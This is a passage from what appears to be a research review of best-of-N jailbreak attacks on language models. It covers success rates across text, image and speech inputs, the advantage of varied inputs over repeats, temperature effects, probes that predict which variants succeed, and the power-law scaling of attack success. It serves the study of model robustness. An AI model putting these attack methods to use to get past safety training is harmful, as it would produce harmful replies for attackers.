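| GPT-5 (GPT-4o) | 17.7% | 18.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen Omni (Qwen VL Plus) | 30.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 45.4% |
| Pixtral Large (Pixtral 12B) | 55.4% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 61.2% |

As in the best-of-N experiment, the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied much less often when a request came with an image. This difference has almost disappeared in their successors. GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o on text but gave harmful replies to more than twice as many of the image prompts. This may be because the older models' difficulty in combining text with pictures partly protected them, but the researchers did not test this, and the two studies may have used different raters. The prompts also do not closely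 match those that Hughes and colleagues used. Of the 363 image versions, 211 kept the harmful part in typed text and added a harmless image, while only 89 put text inside the image.

When Ford and colleagues repeated the test in Mexican Spanish, attacks that relied on wording, such as role-play, became less effective, while those that relied on explicit images became more effective. Qwen Omni replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable of the four models.

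Azulay and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their attacks use pictures to convey a harmful request without stating it explicitly, and each has a plain-text counterpart. They counted only full compliance as success and reported success rates for one reply and for the best of five.

Azulay and colleagues' most cited comparison is for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a coded request succeeded within five replies 40.9% of the time as a picture and 10.7% as text. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically generalise to images. Their results support this for some models and attacks but are mixed overall. Of the 23 pairings of model and attack with both figures, pictures did better in 11 and text in 12. On GPT-5.2, the picture version succeeded more often in one of four pairings, by 8.2% to 5.7%. Visual riddles did worse than written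 ones on all five models with both results. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to models misunderstanding the pictures, and warn that the attacks may grow stronger as models' vision improves.

They also ran an older attack that shows part of the request as text in an image, the closest match in their study to the pictures from 2024. Within five replies, it succeeded on 5.0% of requests to both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.7% to GPT-5.2 and 37.7% to the smaller of two Qwen models. Leading commercial models seem to refuse such pictures nearly every time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also nearly always refused single requests in 2024.

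### Whether extra modalities weaken a model

An attacker can choose whichever modality works best for a request, so a second modality can add risk even if it is safer than text on average, because some requests that fail in text may succeed in it. How much risk it adds depends on the model. At 6,000 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a text-only test would have shown a 45% success rate, while speech reached 59%. On GPT-4o, text alone had already reached 86%, so images and speech could add at most the remaining 14% of requests. They probably add less, since Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to break in one modality tended to be hard in the others, although the correlation was only moderate.

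How developers attach a new modality seems to matter more than which modality it is. Peng and colleagues compared LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, which both use an encoder that produces continuous features. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of plain harmful requests when they were written and 58.9% when they were spoken, while Qwen2-Audio complied with about 7% in either form. Harmful and harmless spoken requests produced nearly indistinguishable representations inside LLaMA-Omni, but distinct ones inside Qwen2-Audio. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were safer with speech than with text, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor understanding of speech.

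Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when weaknesses carry over. Take a request in writing and the same request read aloud. Each produces a distribution of internal states in the model, P_text and P_audio. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. If the divergence is at most δ, then

|probability of a harmful reply to audio − probability of a harmful reply to text| ≤ √(δ/2).

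On the omni-model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated a divergence of 0.02 for one rewording attack, which limits the difference between its average written and spoken scores to 0.10. The attack scored 0.84 in writing and 0.75 aloud, a difference of 0.09. For another attack, the estimated divergence was 3.33, which puts the limit above 1, so it doesn't constrain the scores. That attack scored 0.62 in writing and 0.36 aloud. Chen and colleagues call the effect an "alignment curse", because training a model to treat speech like text also makes text jailbreaks work aloud. But the inequality applies equally to refusals, so the same training should also carry refusals over from text to speech.

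The inequality is too loose to be useful for best-of-N attacks, where small differences in the per-attempt success probability p matter. If p is 0.01%, the chance of success within 7,200 attempts is 51%, and if p is 0.1%, it is 99.9%. To guarantee that p differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between speech and text, the divergence would have to be below 0.000002, which is 10,000 times smaller than the best estimate above. Two modalities could therefore look equally safe in any ordinary test and still have very different success rates at large N.

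### How far the later studies measured scaling

Only large numbers of attempts could reveal such differences, and few of the later studies made them:

| Study | Input | Models | Attempts per request | Results at more than one N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Images, speech | Seven models of 2024 | Up to 7,200 | Yes, full curves |
| Peng and colleagues | Speech | 12, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 600 | No |
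| Feng, Liang and colleagues | Speech | Ten open models | Up to 20 | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Speech | Open models | 10 rounds, partly adaptive | Yes |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Speech with random noise | Two open models | Not varied | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Text, speech | Five omni-models | Not varied | No |
| Ford and colleagues | Text, images | Four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | No |
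| Azulay and colleagues | Text, images | Six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 and 5 | Two points |

The newest commercial models in the table have results for at most five replies, and developers have released stronger models since. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the coded pictures' success rate still rose from 15.1% with one reply to 40.9% with five. On GPT-5.2, it rose from 3.8% to 8.2%.

If every request had the same chance of success, five independent attempts would have raised these rates to 56% and 18%. The smaller rises suggest that the requests left after the first attempts were harder. Two data points cannot show how fast success would grow with more attempts, because that depends on how hard the remaining requests are. If 8.2% of requests succeed within five attempts, further attempts might almost never succeed, or most requests might succeed after a few thousand.

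## Why varied inputs succeed more often than repeated ones

Each attempt in a best-of-N attack changes the form of the input and samples a new reply from the model. An attacker who keeps resending the same input relies only on variation in the replies. A tester who only repeats plain requests may therefore record a success rate far below what varied inputs would reach.

### Two sources of chance

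A variant is a randomly altered version of a request, and q is the chance that one reply to a given variant complies. The request's per-attempt success probability, p, is the average of q over all variants.

Suppose 1% of variants always succeed and the rest always fail, so that p is 1%. An attacker who sends 100 different variants has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one variant at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance, because all 100 attempts have the same result. If every variant instead succeeded 1% of the time, both attackers would have a 63% chance.

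Biroli shows that, in general, trying M different variants is at least as likely to succeed as sampling M replies to one variant. Let q be the probability that a reply to a given variant succeeds, and p the average of q across variants. The probability that M replies to one randomly chosen variant all fail is the average of (1 − q)^M, which is never smaller than (1 − p)^M, the probability that M different variants all fail. New variants are therefore at least as good a choice when a repeat takes as much effort, and their advantage grows with the spread of q. When every q is small, the first few repeats are worth almost as much as new variants.

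This reasoning compares trying new variants with repeating one randomly chosen variant. The unaltered request may have a chance of success above or below p. Random changes could therefore help by raising the average chance of success, by spreading attempts over variants with unequal chances, or both.

### 500 variants against 500 plain repeats

Hughes and colleagues tested whether variation helps by sending each of their 159 requests 500 times unchanged, at temperature 1. They report that varied inputs succeeded more often for every model and every kind of input.

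For text, they report that 500 variants succeeded 3.5 times as often as plain repeats on two models and 22 times as often on a third. However, they seem to have swapped two labels. Their description of the comparison gives success rates of 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their detailed results give 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table below uses the detailed results and assumes the 22-fold gain belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

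| Model (text) | 500 plain repeats | 500 variants, as published | 500 variants, corrected for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 19% | 66% | about 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3% | 57% | about 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 23% | about 15% |

The last column corrects for the upward bias from shuffling, which affects only the runs with variants because the plain runs ended at attempt 500. The bias at any N equals N times the slope of the averaged curve at that point, and we estimate the slope from the published rates at 250 and 1,000 attempts. After the correction, variation still increased the success rate about threefold on GPT-4o, 18-fold on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and twofold on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the Gemini figure is based on roughly 24 successful requests with variants against 11 without.

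The image comparison contains another error. Hughes and colleagues report a 56% success rate for 500 varied images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the same attack reached only 33% after 7,200 attempts. The result for plain images is clearer, as 500 repeats of white text on a black background never succeeded on that model. With speech, 500 variants succeeded three times as often as repeats of the original recording on GPT-4o Realtime and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Shuffling probably inflates these gains too.

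None of these comparisons separates the two ways variation could help, because the repeated input was always unaltered. Hughes and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where they applied the same change to a recording on each of 480 attempts. The success rate kept rising, but much more slowly than when the changes varied. Since both versions used altered recordings, this suggests that variety itself helps, although they tried only one model and one fixed change.

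Random changes also appear to raise the average chance of success. When Biroli doubled the strength of the random noise added to the embeddings of a small Qwen model, the median request's success rate per attempt rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. Stronger noise brought no further gain because the model's replies began to lose coherence. A month before Hughes and colleagues published their attack, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also reported that random augmentations can, with little effort, break the safety training of models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

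### Attacks at temperature 0

At temperature 0, replies have almost no randomness, so an attack has to rely on changes to the input. When Hughes and colleagues sent plain text requests 500 times at this setting, the success rate barely rose on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Up to 10,000 attempts with varied text still succeeded on most of the requests where the attack had worked at temperature 1. The drop in success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the rate fell by more than half. Results for images were similar. The drops were larger for speech, possibly because audio filtering removed some of the variation.

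Lowering the temperature is therefore a weak defence on most of these models. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for repeatable results will still find many of the weaknesses by varying the inputs, but repeating the same input will uncover almost none after the first attempt.

More randomness does not always help the attacker. On Gemini 1.5 Flash with speech, sampling replies at a temperature of 1 worked better than at 1.2. Random changes of intermediate size to the recording also worked better than smaller or larger ones. A change that makes the request unintelligible adds variety but does not help the attack.

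### Which part of the barrier depends on temperature

Biroli offers a formula for how temperature affects the chance that a reply complies:

q = e^(−α − η/T), with a maximum of 1.

The barrier to compliance consists of α, which depends on the request, and η, which differs between variants. Only η is divided by the temperature T, so raising T lowers the barrier a difficult variant adds but leaves α unchanged.

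Biroli estimated an average α of about 1.8 for requests to the small Qwen model. For a request with α = 1.8, a variant with η = 2.4 succeeds on 0.14% of attempts at temperature 0.5, 1.5% at temperature 1 and 3.3% at temperature 1.5. For a variant with η = 0.1, the figures are 13.5%, 15.0% and 15.5%, so temperature hardly matters once the attacker has found such a favourable variant.

Biroli tested the formula by attacking 100 requests at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. The estimated average of α stayed about the same across these temperatures. The formula predicted success at the other four temperatures using only data from temperature 1. Its error was between an eighth and a quarter of that of a rival formula that divided the whole barrier by T.

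The formula can't hold down to temperature 0. As T approaches 0, q approaches 0 for every variant with a positive η, so the attack would stop working. But Hughes and colleagues found that it kept working at temperature 0, where some inputs succeeded every time. Biroli's tests covered one small model and went no lower than 0.5, so the formula is best read as describing ordinary sampling temperatures.

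### How often a successful input works again

If an attack succeeds through a lucky reply, sending the same input again should usually fail. If it succeeds because it found a good variant, the input should keep working. Hughes and colleagues checked by resending each successful text or image input 100 times:

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
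| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| Average of the six | 28.6% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

At temperature 0, most inputs worked either nearly always or almost never. Hughes and colleagues give averages of 32% and 47% for text in a caption, but their own figures do not support these, so the averages here are calculated from the individual results.

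For speech, successful recordings were each resent 200 times to Gemini 1.5 Flash. On average, 15% of the replies were harmful, but the median recording got harmful replies only about 2% of the time, so a minority of recordings worked often and many hardly ever worked again.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover inputs that work reliably. Most successful inputs were unreliable, but when tried again they still worked far more often than a new variant would. A variant with twice the chance of success is twice as likely to be the one the attack finds, so the expected repeat rate for a request is the average of q² divided by the average of q, where q is a variant's chance of success. If all variants had the same 1% chance, a successful input would work again only 1% of the time.

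When variants that had succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were sent again, they worked 46% of the time. Easy requests can't explain this rate, because more than half of the requests that eventually succeeded took over 50 attempts. The figures are consistent with a request that has a 1% chance of success per attempt having about 2% of variants that work roughly half the time, while the rest almost never work. The attacker's main difficulty with such a request is finding a good variant. Many of the successes on Gemini 1.5 Flash with speech look more like chance successes from variants that rarely work.

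Small changes could also make a successful variant less effective. Resending a successful recording unchanged to Gemini 1.5 Flash worked 14.6% of the time. When the researchers reapplied the same changes to the original recording, the audio software produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly in over half of its sample values, and the rate fell to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" to the request reduced it to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech by 10% cut it to about a tenth. This helps explain why their step-by-step searches for better recordings failed, since small changes to a successful recording usually made it worse.

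A developer who replays a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal has therefore not shown that the report was wrong. The judge's verdict on the same response can also vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested best-of-N and three adaptive attacks on five open models, and counted an input as successful only if a judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, with the largest drop for best-of-N on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0.

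That would be unlikely if the model had written a new, random reply for each verdict, so the drop seems to reflect how often the judge reversed its verdict. Changing the target model's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The test used only ten requests, so each one accounted for 10 percentage points.

### The search for a visible pattern

To find out what successful variants have in common, Hughes and colleagues gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful text inputs and asked them to describe each group. The descriptions did not differ significantly.

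The researchers examined speech more closely, where each random change has a numerical value. Changes that worked tended to resemble one another, perhaps because models are more vulnerable to unusual-sounding audio. But the researchers found no link between the type of change and the topic of the request. They also processed 1,804 altered recordings, half of them successful, with the encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition model. Successful and unsuccessful recordings did not form separate groups.

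The statistical models that had barely beaten guessing did slightly better without information about the original recording and worst without information about the random changes, so the changes carried a little information.

One hint of a pattern came from Gemini 1.5 Flash's descriptions of the recordings. According to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary of these descriptions, Gemini more often described successful recordings as robotic and monotone, and unsuccessful ones as human and expressive. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether this pattern could predict success on new recordings.

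From these results and the temperature-0 runs, they argue that the added variance matters more than the properties of any particular change.

### Predicting success from inside the model

Biroli looked inside the model and had much more success at predicting which variants would work. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers for every token. Biroli trained a probe, a linear formula, to predict a variant's success rate from the numbers at the last token of the input, before the model began its reply. The probe had to predict which variants of a request would do better than that request's average.

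On requests left out of its training data, the probe explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (R² = 0.69). In a comparison of five models, R² ranged from 0.19 on Gemma 2 9B to 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the remaining variation was noise in the measured success rates, which no probe could explain. On Gemma, noise accounted for more than half of the total variation.

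This is compatible with Hughes and colleagues finding no pattern, because they had much less information. They studied speech inputs to the Gemini models, which are closed, so they could examine only the inputs and the encodings from an unrelated speech recogniser. Whether an input succeeds depends on how the target model processes it, and Biroli's R² on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.24 at layer 4 to 0.67 at layer 31 of 36. Biroli also measured each variant's success rate over many replies, up to 1,000 in the most detailed run, whereas Hughes and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of a single reply. A variant that works 15% of the time usually fails on a single try, so even a perfect estimate of q would have predicted their outcomes imperfectly.

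Biroli then tested whether the signal the probe had found affects compliance. For 30 requests to the 3-billion-parameter model, Biroli adjusted the random noise slightly in the direction the probe associated with success. The share of replies flagged as harmful rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. An equally small adjustment in the opposite direction lowered it to 2.2%, and larger adjustments in random directions left it almost unchanged. So particular changes matter, at least on this model. An attacker who cannot see inside the model cannot identify them in advance, which is why sending many random variants works better than relying on one.

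Biroli's finding that R² is zero before the first layer may be only weak evidence that the probe does not simply react to the words of the input. The noise affected only the words of the request, while the last token of a chat input is normally a marker that is the same for every variant. R² would then have to be zero at that point.

The judge's false alarms are a bigger problem. In a manual check of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, so the probe may partly predict what triggers false alarms. With a stricter judge, 79% of flagged replies were harmful. Adjusting the noise still moved the success rate in the expected directions under that judge, but the rates were about ten times lower. The probe was also trained on noise added to embeddings, and Biroli does not report how well it predicts the success of scrambled text.

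## How differences between requests produce a power law

Some variants of a request are more likely to succeed than others, but for an attacker who sends a new variant each time, only the average success probability per attempt, p, matters. Requests also differ in p, and these differences determine how the success rate over a whole test set grows with N.

### The curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted

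Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described most of their results:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b).

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. The left-hand side is zero when every request has succeeded and grows as the success rate falls. When most requests have succeeded, it almost equals the failure rate, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. At an ASR of 90%, for example, it is 0.105 and the failure rate is 0.10, compared with 0.69 and 0.50 at an ASR of 50%.

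The formula is a power law. Multiplying N by 10 always multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−b), so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b sets the line's steepness, and a sets its height.

To fit the line, Hughes and colleagues averaged the success rates over 100 shuffles of the recorded attempts. They spaced the values of N evenly on a logarithmic scale so that the many points at large N would not dominate. They then dropped the first five points and ran an ordinary linear regression. The line fitted well for many models, with text, image and speech inputs. They describe b as consistent for many models and the height of the line as highly variable.

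Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the same formula to the text results and list the constants. The last three columns below give −log(ASR) calculated from the published success rates:

| Model | a | b | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.64 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
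| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.26 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. That factor is roughly 0.5 on Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 0.41 for both tenfold increases on GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus fits a power law less well because its curve levels off at large N.

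The exponents are only loosely similar. Halving −log(ASR) takes about 4 times as many attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 15 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the line is extended back to a single attempt, the constant a gives an ASR of e^(−a), which is about 7% for Claude 3 Opus and 0.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The constants are also less certain than a straight line makes them look. Shuffling inflates the success rates below the maximum N, which makes the line too flat and b too small. On GPT-4o, correcting for this would raise the average exponent between 100 and 10,000 attempts from about 0.38 to about 0.45. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* raises a more general problem.

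Linear regression assumes that points are independent and equally noisy. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), points on a success curve are neither, since they all come from the same recorded attempts.

### Why the power law was a puzzle

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that simple probability seems to predict an exponential curve instead of a power law. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, that chance halves every 69 attempts. The decline is far slower under a power law with b = 0.4, where each halving takes 5.7 times as many total attempts as the one before.

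Their explanation has four steps:

1. Attempts at one request are independent and all have the same success probability p.
2. The chance that the request survives N attempts is therefore (1 − p)^N.
3. Requests differ in p, and many of them have a p close to zero.
4. The failure rate of the test set is the average of (1 − p)^N over its requests. If p has the right distribution near zero, this average falls as a power of N, although each term in it falls exponentially.

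The second step follows from the first by arithmetic, and the fourth is a mathematical result. The explanation therefore depends on two empirical claims: that attempts are independent with a fixed p, and that p varies between requests in a particular way.

### The two theorems

Let f(p) be the density of p, which describes how common each value of p is among requests. The first theorem gives a sufficient condition for a power law. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants, then for large N

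−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. It contributes a constant here, about 2.2 when b = 0.4.

The result holds because, for small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). A request is likely to survive N attempts only if its p is around 1/N or smaller, and the share of requests with p below 1/N is (C/b) × N^(−b). The full calculation adds up the survivors at every p. Substituting u = Np gives

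∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b).

The second theorem is the converse. If −log(ASR@N) is close to A × N^(−b) for large N, then f(p) must be close to (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1) near zero. This requires f to be reasonably smooth near zero and no group of requests to have p = 0. If 5% of requests could never succeed, the success rate would level off at 95% and stop following the power law.

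Only the density of p near zero affects the exponent b. If that density is finite and above zero, as when all values of p are equally common, then b = 1. If p has a minimum above zero, there is no power law, and the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. The exponents fitted to the jailbreaking results are all below 1, which implies that the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. With b = 0.3, the share of requests with p below 0.01% is about half the share with p below 0.1%, so very hard requests remain common even when the threshold is much stricter.

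*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law in this way for repeated attempts at difficult tasks. It assumed that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The theorems are more general because they don't assume a particular family of distributions.

### A worked example

Suppose p follows the distribution Beta(0.4, 4). The average p is 0.4 ÷ 4.4, or 9.1%, but 30% of requests have a p below 1%, and 12% have a p below 0.1%. For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the expected success rate is

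ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)].

For large N the failure rate is proportional to N^(−α), so here b = 0.4. The second parameter, β, changes the height of the curve but not the exponent. The last column below shows what would happen if every request had the average p:

| Attempts (N) | ASR@N, p varies | Average p of requests still unbroken | ASR@N, every p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
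| 1 | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 2.8% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 0.38% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 0.040% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 0.0040% | over 99.9% |

The two test sets are equally vulnerable to a single attempt, but after 100 attempts about a quarter of the requests in the varied set are still unbroken, compared with almost none in the uniform set. In the varied set, the easy requests tend to break early, so those that remain are increasingly hard. After N failures, the average p of the remaining requests is 0.4 ÷ (4.4 + N), or roughly 0.4/N when N is large. Each further attempt therefore breaks about 0.4/N of the remaining requests, so the unbroken share falls as N^(−0.4).

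The slow growth depends entirely on the hard requests. Removing the 12% of requests with a p below 0.1% would raise ASR@10,000 from 95.8% to over 99.99%. In their lay summary, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the power law to "a small number of extremely hard tasks". On some models the number is not small, since half the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on all 10,000 attempts.

### The check on 159 requests

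Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They estimated p for each request and found that, on most models, the estimates were concentrated near zero, as the theorems require. A relative of the Beta distribution fitted the estimates well once it had an adjustable maximum, because the largest values of p were often nearer 1% or 10% than 100%.

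They also calculated b in two ways, from the slope of the success curve and from the fitted distribution of p. The two values agreed closely for small Pythia language models on mathematics problems, and less closely for jailbreaking. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how Hughes and colleagues collected the jailbreaking data. The mathematics runs included 10,000 attempts at every problem, but the jailbreaking runs stopped at the first success.

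A run that stops at its first success gives only a rough estimate of p. If the success comes on attempt n, the natural estimate is 1/n, which is too high on average because an early success produces a very large value. For a request with a true p of 1%, the estimate averages 4.7%.

The data also cannot cover the region that the theorems describe, where p approaches zero. A run of 10,000 failures shows only that p is probably below about 0.03%, so for half the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the test gives only an upper limit on p. The results fit the explanation of Schaeffer and colleagues, but other distributions, such as the log-normal one that Biroli prefers, can look similar over the range tested.

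### Why Llama 3 8B did not follow the law

On the ordinary Llama 3 8B model, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts, so the distribution of p had no tail near zero. If the smallest p in a test set is p_min, the failure rate is at most (1 − p_min)^N, which falls exponentially with N. This was the only model that didn't follow a power law and the only one without a visible group of very hard requests, which supports their account.

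This seems to conflict with the 94% success rate Hughes and colleagues report for the same model. But people had overruled some of the judge's verdicts, and before they did, the judge may well have accepted a reply for every request. If Schaeffer and colleagues used those earlier verdicts, that would also explain why their fitted curves for the other six models are one to six percentage points above the published success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts.

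In that case, some of the successes behind Llama 3's steep curve were false. Continuing those runs might have revealed a few much harder requests, and even a handful would change the end of the curve. A sample of 159 requests also cannot rule out that other requests are very hard for Llama 3.

### Whether the same requests are hard for different models

The explanation requires real differences in difficulty between requests. Luck alone can make equally difficult requests break after very different numbers of attempts.

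Hughes and colleagues checked this by ranking the requests by the number of attempts each one took, with requests that were never broken tied in last place. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they ran the attack on GPT-4o-mini again with new random choices, the rankings correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. If all requests had the same p, their order would be random and the correlation would be close to zero, so the high correlations are good evidence that difficulty varies.

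Rankings of requests by difficulty typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 between models. That is not far below the correlation between repeated runs on one model, which suggests that the order of difficulty is largely the same across models. The number of attempts needed was less consistent, and the same request could take a few attempts on one model and thousands on another.

The Llama 3 model with circuit breaking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. Hughes and colleagues suggest that circuit breaking offers a different kind of protection. The large number of ties among the model's unbroken requests is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had about as many ties and the researchers do not report unusually low correlations for it.

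Because difficulty depends partly on the request, the exponent b describes a model and a test set together. A set with more borderline requests could give the same model a different exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws may appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. Both are reasons not to assume that real attackers' requests would produce the same exponent, though neither would make the measured curves wrong.

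### When attempts are not independent

The first premise, that attempts at a request are independent and share the same p, is hard to test. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each request and report that failure fell exponentially, as expected, but these plots could not have revealed a p that changed during the run. The estimator they describe using ignores the order of the recorded attempts, and when a record contains several successes, the estimated curve is close to exponential for small N whatever the order.

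They acknowledge that calling the jailbreaking attempts independent is not fully accurate, because runs stopped at the first success and attempts went out in batches of 60. They consider this a minor correction that leaves their theorems unchanged. That is reasonable, since stopping early affects how well one can estimate p but does not make one attempt influence another.

Biroli provides better evidence that p is stable, having measured it for each request in two separate runs. One run used 100 variants with 300 replies to each, and the other used 10,000 variants with one reply to each. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.85 for a small Qwen model and 0.96 for a larger one.

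The premise fails when an attacker keeps resending one variant, because all the replies share that variant's chance of success. For a typical request to the smaller Qwen model, Biroli's fitted values imply that 100 new variants would have a 99% chance of producing at least one reply that the judge flags, while 100 replies to one randomly chosen variant would have only a 66% chance. Averaged over variants, the chance that every reply to a single variant fails follows a power law in the number of replies, even though there is only one request. This happens because variants of one request differ in their chance of success, just as requests do.

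A power law could also arise if p changed between attempts. If a provider became more suspicious as attempts accumulated, so that the chance of success on attempt N fell in proportion to 1/N, the probability that all N attempts on a single request fail would fall as a power of N. Under the second theorem, a power law implies differences between requests only if p is fixed across attempts. The agreement between repeated runs makes it unlikely that a changing p is the main explanation for the results of Hughes and colleagues, but a changing p could matter for attacks on services that react to their users' behaviour.

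Independence also depends on whether the attacker stays with one request. Feng and colleagues, who attacked GPT-4.1-mini with text, contrast repeated attempts at one randomly chosen request with attempts that each use a new one. In the second case, every attempt has the same average chance of success, so the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With p distributed as in the worked example, 100 attempts at one random request have a 73.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 99.99% for 100 attempts at different random requests. The second calculation applies to a provider that wants to know whether any harmful reply will get through, and ASR@N would underestimate its risk.

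## Whether the power law holds at large numbers of attempts

Hughes and colleagues stopped at 10,000 attempts per request, by which point the attack had succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o. Someone attacking an open model could make many more attempts. If the curve for GPT-4o kept following a power law with an exponent of 0.4, the attack would still fail on about 1.8% of requests after a million attempts. If the exponent rose to 0.8 beyond 10,000 attempts, it would fail on only 0.3%.

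Two studies from 2026 dispute that the power law's exponent stays fixed. One adds an exponential term when the attack is strong. The other argues that the exponent never becomes constant and that the exponential term may come from testing too few requests.

The failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, N, only if the test set has many requests with a tiny per-attempt success probability p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues to test sets with very few such requests. If the density of p near zero is at most a constant multiple of e^(−c/p^a), where c and a are positive constants, the failure rate falls faster than any power of N.

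### An exponential term under strong attack

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with the same requests plus adversarial text, which two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, had generated to make refusals less likely. The researchers sampled many replies and used another language model, Mistral-7B, to judge them. Their k is the number of replies sampled for the same input, so they tested resampling without the random augmentations of a best-of-N attack.

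For plain requests, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of k. With the added text it could fall much faster, and they describe it with the formula

failure rate ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where C is a constant and ν plays the same role as the exponent b.

The new constant, μ, depends on the safest request. A single reply is safe with probability 1 − p, and Halder and colleagues assume that the highest value of this probability across requests is e^(−μ). If μ is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety. If μ is above zero, every request has at least a 1 − e^(−μ) chance of a harmful reply, which is roughly μ when μ is small. For example, when μ is 0.01, every reply has at least about a 1% chance of being harmful.

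The formula follows from writing each request's probability of a safe reply as e^(−μ) × (1 − ε), where ε is zero for the safest possible request and larger for less safe ones. The chance that k replies are all safe is then e^(−μk) × (1 − ε)^k. The first factor is the same for every request, and the second, averaged over requests, follows a power law in k if the share of requests with ε below a small value x is proportional to x^ν. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived the special case ν = 1, in which the density of p is proportional to 1/p above some minimum and failure falls as (1 − minimum)^k ÷ k.

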